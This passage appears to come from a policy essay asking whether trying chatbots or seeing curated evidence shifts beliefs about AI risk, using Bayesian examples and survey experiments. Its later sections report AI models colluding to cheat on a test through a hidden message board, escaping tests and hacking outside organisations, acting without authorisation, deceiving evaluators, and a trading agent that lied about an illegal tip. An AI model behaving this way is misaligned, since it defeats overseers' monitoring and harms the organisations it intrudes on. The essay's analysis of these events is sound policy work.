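Suppose an official who used to practise law thinks there is a 20% chance that AI can draft a competent legal brief. An AI company then shows her a good one. If AI does have this ability, there is a 95% chance that the company could show her a good brief. If it doesn't, the chance is still 50%, because the company's staff can try many cases beforehand and show only the best result.

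Of 1,000 claims that each have a 20% chance of being true, 200 would be true and 800 false. Good demonstrations would appear for 190 of the true claims and 400 of the false ones. Since 190 of these 590 demonstrations, or 32%, support a true claim, a good demonstration should raise the official's belief in a claim from 20% to 32%.

Next she tests the AI herself, with a case she once argued and knows thoroughly. A competent AI would pass 80% of the time and an incompetent one 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 160 true ones and 40 false ones would pass the test, so a pass should raise her belief from 20% to 80%. If the AI had failed, her belief should have dropped to 5%.

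| What the official sees, starting from a belief of 20% | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good brief in the company's demonstration | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| A pass in a test she chose and can check | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| A pass in a test she chose but can't check | 80% | 60% | 25% |

The last row shows the risk of trusting hands-on experience too much. Someone who can't tell a sound brief from a merely fluent one will approve many bad briefs, so her own test is weaker evidence than the company's demonstration. The New York lawyers who filed invented citations in 2023 had chosen their own questions and didn't check the answers, though they had the training to do so.

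A pleasant, useful conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence about whether future AI systems could be catastrophic, because it is about as likely either way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the catastrophic claim is true. If such a conversation is 90% likely when the claim is true and 88% likely when it is false, their belief rises to 10.2%. A test in which an AI agent deceives its supervisor should count for more. If that result is 60% likely when the claim is true and 30% likely when it is false, their belief rises to 18%. Hardly anyone will see such a result in ordinary use of ChatGPT, so people have to hear about it from whoever ran the test.

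Bayes' rule describes how people should change their minds. Whether they actually do it this way is a matter for experiments.

### Experiments on using a chatbot

Surveys generally find that people who use AI are less worried about it. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. They asked how often people used a tool such as ChatGPT and how worried they were about eight possible outcomes, including robot carers, conscious robots and faked recordings in an election. On seven-point scales, people with experience of such tools scored 0.26 points lower on concern and 0.86 points higher on support for developing AI further. The gap in concern was about as large as the one between men and women.

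This can't show that using AI reassured anybody. People who like new technology are more likely to open a ChatGPT account, and more likely to support AI whether or not they open one. Palm and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by adjusting for trust in science, attitudes to innovation, gender, education and several other differences, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured.

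*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a British experiment from July 2023 that avoids this problem. The researchers recruited 1,041 working-age adults who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them all the same three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated passage. They told a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and the other half not to. Everyone then answered questions about AI and politics.

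Contrary to the researchers' predictions, using ChatGPT did not make people more worried about losing their jobs or more negative about AI. People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it.

They did want the government to do more in other ways. Support for state-provided training rose, and people placed themselves further left politically. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to gain from AI but thought others would lose out. If so, half an hour with ChatGPT made people more willing to help displaced workers and less willing to restrict the technology, which is nearly the opposite of what the Franck committee would have wanted from a demonstration.

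There are three reasons for caution. Everyone in the study already had an account, and though 23% said they never used it, for most participants this was not a first encounter. The researchers also chose the tasks, all of which suited a chatbot. Someone who had caught ChatGPT inventing a polling station might have formed a different opinion. Finally, few workplaces had adopted such tools by mid-2023. *Does AI change what people expect from government*, the University of St.Gallen's summary of the research, notes that people may come to see more risk to their own jobs as more companies use AI.

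An earlier American experiment, reported in Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, did reach many first-time users. Between 27 January and 21 February 2023, Noy and Zhang paid 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, to complete two writing tasks. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and were given guidance on using it. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. About two thirds of the ChatGPT group had never used it.

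With ChatGPT, people finished their second task in 40% less time, and independent graders rated the work 18% better. They became both more concerned and more excited about AI's effect on their occupation, and slightly more optimistic on balance. When Noy and Zhang asked again two weeks later, all these changes in attitude had disappeared.

The difference in use lasted longer than the difference in attitudes. After two months, 42% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the other group. The two groups' attitudes may have converged partly because people in the second group were encountering ChatGPT on their own, at work or in the news. But anyone hoping to win support for a law by giving people a first encounter with AI should probably not count on the effect lasting more than two weeks.

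The two experiments agree less on jobs, where concern rose in the American one but not in the British one. The Americans were newer to ChatGPT and answered about their occupation in general, while the British answered about their own job over the next five years. Five months of news coverage also separated the studies. Neither experiment found the lasting alarm that would help explain why American concern about AI jumped in 2023 and stayed high.

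### Chatting compared with discussing the issue

In the experiments so far, people used a chatbot for work. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had people talk to one about policy. Their 4,088 American participants each gave their views on a set of policy proposals before and after chatting with one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed the proposals with the model. The control group also chatted with a model, but had a short conversation about travel.

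Just over half of the 65 proposals were about chatbots themselves, including how human they should seem and which sources they should use. The researchers thought merely talking to a chatbot might change people's minds about these proposals, and they used the travel conversations to test this.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes in people's views with results from deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, debates in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the same survey again. The average views of people who had discussed the proposals with an AI model tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The researchers found no sign of this shift among people who had talked about travel instead, on the chatbot proposals or any others.

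The arguments, rather than the experience of chatting, seem to have changed people's minds. That fits the Bayesian example, since a good tip about Lisbon gives little evidence about how chatbots ought to choose their sources. In the discussions, the chatbot selected and presented information, so its answers were closer to curated evidence than to a demonstration.

This evidence is weaker than it may look. The comparison would miss any shift in the travel group's views that went in a different direction from the shifts in the deliberative polls. By the time of the study, many Americans had used chatbots for years, so they had little to learn from one more short conversation. None of the chatbot proposals listed dealt with catastrophic risk.

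### Experiments on headlines, warnings and scenarios

Warnings about catastrophe change what people believe by a modest amount. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw items about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none.

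Reading the items about existential risk raised participants' rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they still thought present harms more likely. Their worry about present harms did not consistently fall, which counts against the complaint, common among critics of the Bletchley summit, that talk of distant catastrophe distracts the public from current problems. However, the experiments tested ordinary readers. A summit has a limited agenda, so one topic can take time from another even if the public can worry about both.

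Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people read the headlines, so their results can't show whether the effect lasts longer than the two weeks in which attitudes faded in Noy and Zhang's experiment. It would be unfair to count that fading against hands-on experience, because Hoes and Gilardi did no follow-up on the headlines.

People may also change their beliefs without changing their policy preferences. Haslberger and colleagues review earlier experiments on automation, which had mixed results. In one from Spain, people given information about the risks of new technology became more inclined to slow it down, but no more inclined to compensate those who lost out. In a series by another researcher, information about automation changed people's beliefs about the danger to jobs but not which policies they supported.

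There is some reason to expect beliefs about AI's risks to affect support for rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 national survey of Americans and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning some systems. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support these measures, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These are correlations, and an existing dislike of AI may lead someone both to report high risk and to support a ban.

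How much a demonstration should persuade people also depends on how far they can trust whoever presents it. The company's legal brief was weak evidence because the company could hide its failures. The same brief would be stronger evidence if it came from an adviser with nothing to sell, such as Arati Prabhakar.

Campaigners disagree about what to show people. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper the European think tank CFG wrote with two communications groups, argues that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture how the threat would affect them. It recommends talking about nearer harms, such as losing a job. That may be good advice for building a movement, but a public mobilised about jobs will ask for job protection, and might have no particular view on whether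 a company should test if its next model could help someone make biological weapons.

Writing personalised scenarios with an AI also made distant policy risks feel close, according to *The As-If Machine* (2026). The paper reports two experiments, one on cuts to science funding and the other on the security of satellites. Each randomly assigned people to read an expert's story about the risk, to spend six or seven minutes writing a personalised scenario about it with an AI, or to write with the AI about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

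A scenario that an AI invents about someone's own life is not evidence of a risk, because the AI will write it whether or not the risk is real. If the scenario still makes the danger feel closer, then hands-on experience may persuade partly because people take part in it, regardless of what it proves. This could help someone grasp a real danger that they know about only from a report, but it would work equally well for a false one.

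None of these experiments compares ordinary use of a chatbot with a demonstration of dangerous behaviour. The studies of use and the studies of warnings also measured different opinions on different scales, so the directions of their effects can be compared but not the sizes. Ordinary use made people somewhat less inclined to see AI as a threat, while warnings made them somewhat more inclined to.

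### Demonstrations and briefings for legislators

Evidence about legislators is mostly anecdotal. Attendees said that Senator Blumenthal's cloned voice, the demonstrations at Bletchley and Biden's session with ChatGPT impressed the people present. Nobody seems to have asked those people for their views beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether their views changed.

Campaign groups have continued the practice since 2023. CivAI, an American non-profit, shows officials how AI can produce deepfakes and scam messages aimed at a particular person. Like the cloned voice, these demonstrations make the danger of fraud obvious at once, but not the danger of losing control of AI.

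ControlAI, a British group, has relied more on conversation. Its staff brief members of Parliament individually on the risk of losing control of AI. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. These briefings are a simple form of curated evidence, and they produced a more definite result than any of the demonstrations did.

But a politician who agrees to a meeting about AI risk is probably more open to the argument than one who declines. Signing a statement also takes little effort. A year later, Britain still relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing.

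### DeepSeek, January 2025

In late January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones at a lower cost. The release resembled ChatGPT's in some respects. R1 was free to use, the app went to the top of Apple's American download chart, and people could ask it whatever they liked. DeepSeek also published the model weights, so engineers could run and examine their own copies, which OpenAI had not allowed with ChatGPT.

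The political reaction was very different from the one in 2023. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call", and others compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Within days, Italy's data protection authority, which had forced ChatGPT offline two years earlier, blocked the app. Several governments banned it from official devices, and in February a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a similar ban for the US federal government.

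On 8 April a House subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek. Brian Babin, the science committee's chairman, said it was meant to examine DeepSeek's effect on American technological leadership, innovation and national security. A witness from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, concluded that winning an "AI Cold War" had become one of Congress's top concerns. He recommended, among other things, opening up energy markets, recruiting foreign talent and stopping states from passing their own AI rules.

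In May 2023 senators who had just tried ChatGPT discussed licences for AI models. In 2025 the release of R1, a free chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek, led them to discuss how to move faster. Using the chatbots can't explain the difference, because talking to R1 felt much like talking to an American model. Washington was alarmed by who had made R1, how little it reportedly cost to run and where users' data might go, all of which people learned from the news.

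Users did discover one thing for themselves, that the app would not answer questions about the killing of protesters near Tiananmen Square in 1989. This test, which users chose themselves, was highly informative because an uncensored chatbot would almost certainly have answered. The refusal supported a claim about Chinese censorship that most American legislators already believed.

The Franck committee warned that showing the world a powerful technology without an agreement would start a race. DeepSeek's release shows that a demonstration can push even the country that was ahead to race. It doesn't show that hands-on experience always leads to rivalry, since control of the White House and the Senate had also changed parties, and the new leadership was already talking about competition with China.

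### Agents outside their test environments, 2026

The disclosures of summer 2026 were nearly the opposite of ChatGPT's release. Officials learned that AI systems had done something alarming, but no member of the public had used those systems or watched them do it.

The events had begun that spring inside OpenAI. According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), a group of models meant to answer questions about cybersecurity started working together to cheat. They set up a secret message board to exchange notes, and staff did not notice for weeks. OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had escaped a test. About a week later, Anthropic reported that its models had also escaped a test and had hacked three organisations (ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026)).

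In August, an official British safety evaluation found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online and showed signs of deception (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

The EU's AI Office then sent both companies its requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced this at a summit in Dublin in October (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Bot Mutiny). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

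All of this evidence is curated, and the companies that supplied the first of it had a strong interest in how it looked. Bayes' rule explains why officials could still take it seriously. A company has many reasons to exaggerate what its product does well, but few to falsely claim that its product broke into other people's computers. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI agent has escaped a test and hacked an outside organisation. Suppose also that the company would report this 30% of the time if it had happened and 1% of the time if it had not. A report should then raise the official's belief to 77%, nearly as high as the self-chosen test raised belief about the legal brief.

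It is fair to suspect that AI companies issue vague warnings because they profit from seeming to have powerful technology. That suspicion is much less convincing when a company makes an admission that names a victim, invites lawsuits and can bring a fine, especially if the victim can inspect its own computers.

The disclosures also had an advantage over ChatGPT's launch in that they gave direct evidence about loss of control, which senators in 2023 had learned about entirely from witnesses. People using the same companies' chatbots that spring could not have inferred what the disclosures revealed.

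The case is a poor test of persuasion in one respect, because the Commission did not need to be won over to regulating AI. It already had a law, an office to enforce it and a duty to look into serious incidents. Without the AI Act, the same disclosures might have led only to a conference. Outside organisations had also suffered real intrusions, so this was no longer a harmless demonstration. It was a focusing event by Thomas Birkland's narrow definition, with identifiable victims, and officials tend to respond to such events whether or not they have tried the technology.

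### The case for each

One argument for hands-on experience is that it requires less trust. A voter or a suspicious senator can see that ChatGPT can write a speech without believing anything OpenAI says. The test costs almost nothing, and its results can embarrass the company. People in a hundred countries can also run it at once, a larger audience than any briefing has reached.

Using AI over several years also gives people evidence about where it may be heading. One conversation provides little such evidence, but someone who tried ChatGPT in 2022 and uses a current model in 2026 has seen how quickly AI has improved, which makes forecasts of much more capable systems easier to believe. Officials who had never used a chatbot might have read the disclosures of 2026 as science fiction. On this view, trying AI gives people a reason to listen to expert warnings, though it does not replace them.

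The argument for curated evidence is that some of the worst possible dangers are rare, hidden or still in the future, and a few would be illegal to test. Legislators should not, for example, try to make a virus to find out whether a model can help. Companies also train their public chatbots to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, so ordinary use reveals more of the underlying models' useful abilities than their dangerous ones. In the British experiment, half an hour of useful work left participants less worried about AI and less interested in limits, as one would expect if people generalise from ordinary use.

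Trying AI seems to be the better way to learn what it can do now, provided that users can check the answers. Curated evidence is better for judging whether AI is dangerous, and is often the only evidence available. The Franck committee wanted its audience to understand a danger and agree to control it. The experiments suggest that having people use a popular product for everyday work is a poor way to achieve that, although they tested ordinary adults in 2023, not ministers.

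A demonstration can share the best feature of hands-on experience if the audience chooses the test. At Bletchley, Apollo Research showed delegates an AI stock trader that acted on an illegal tip and lied about it. A sceptical delegate might reasonably have wondered how many scenarios the researchers had tried before finding that one. Suppose the delegate had instead written a new scenario on the spot, asked for fifty runs, and counted how often the model cheated. A high count would have been hard to explain away, and from a low one the delegates would have learned that the model rarely cheated in that scenario, which the prepared demonstration could not show.
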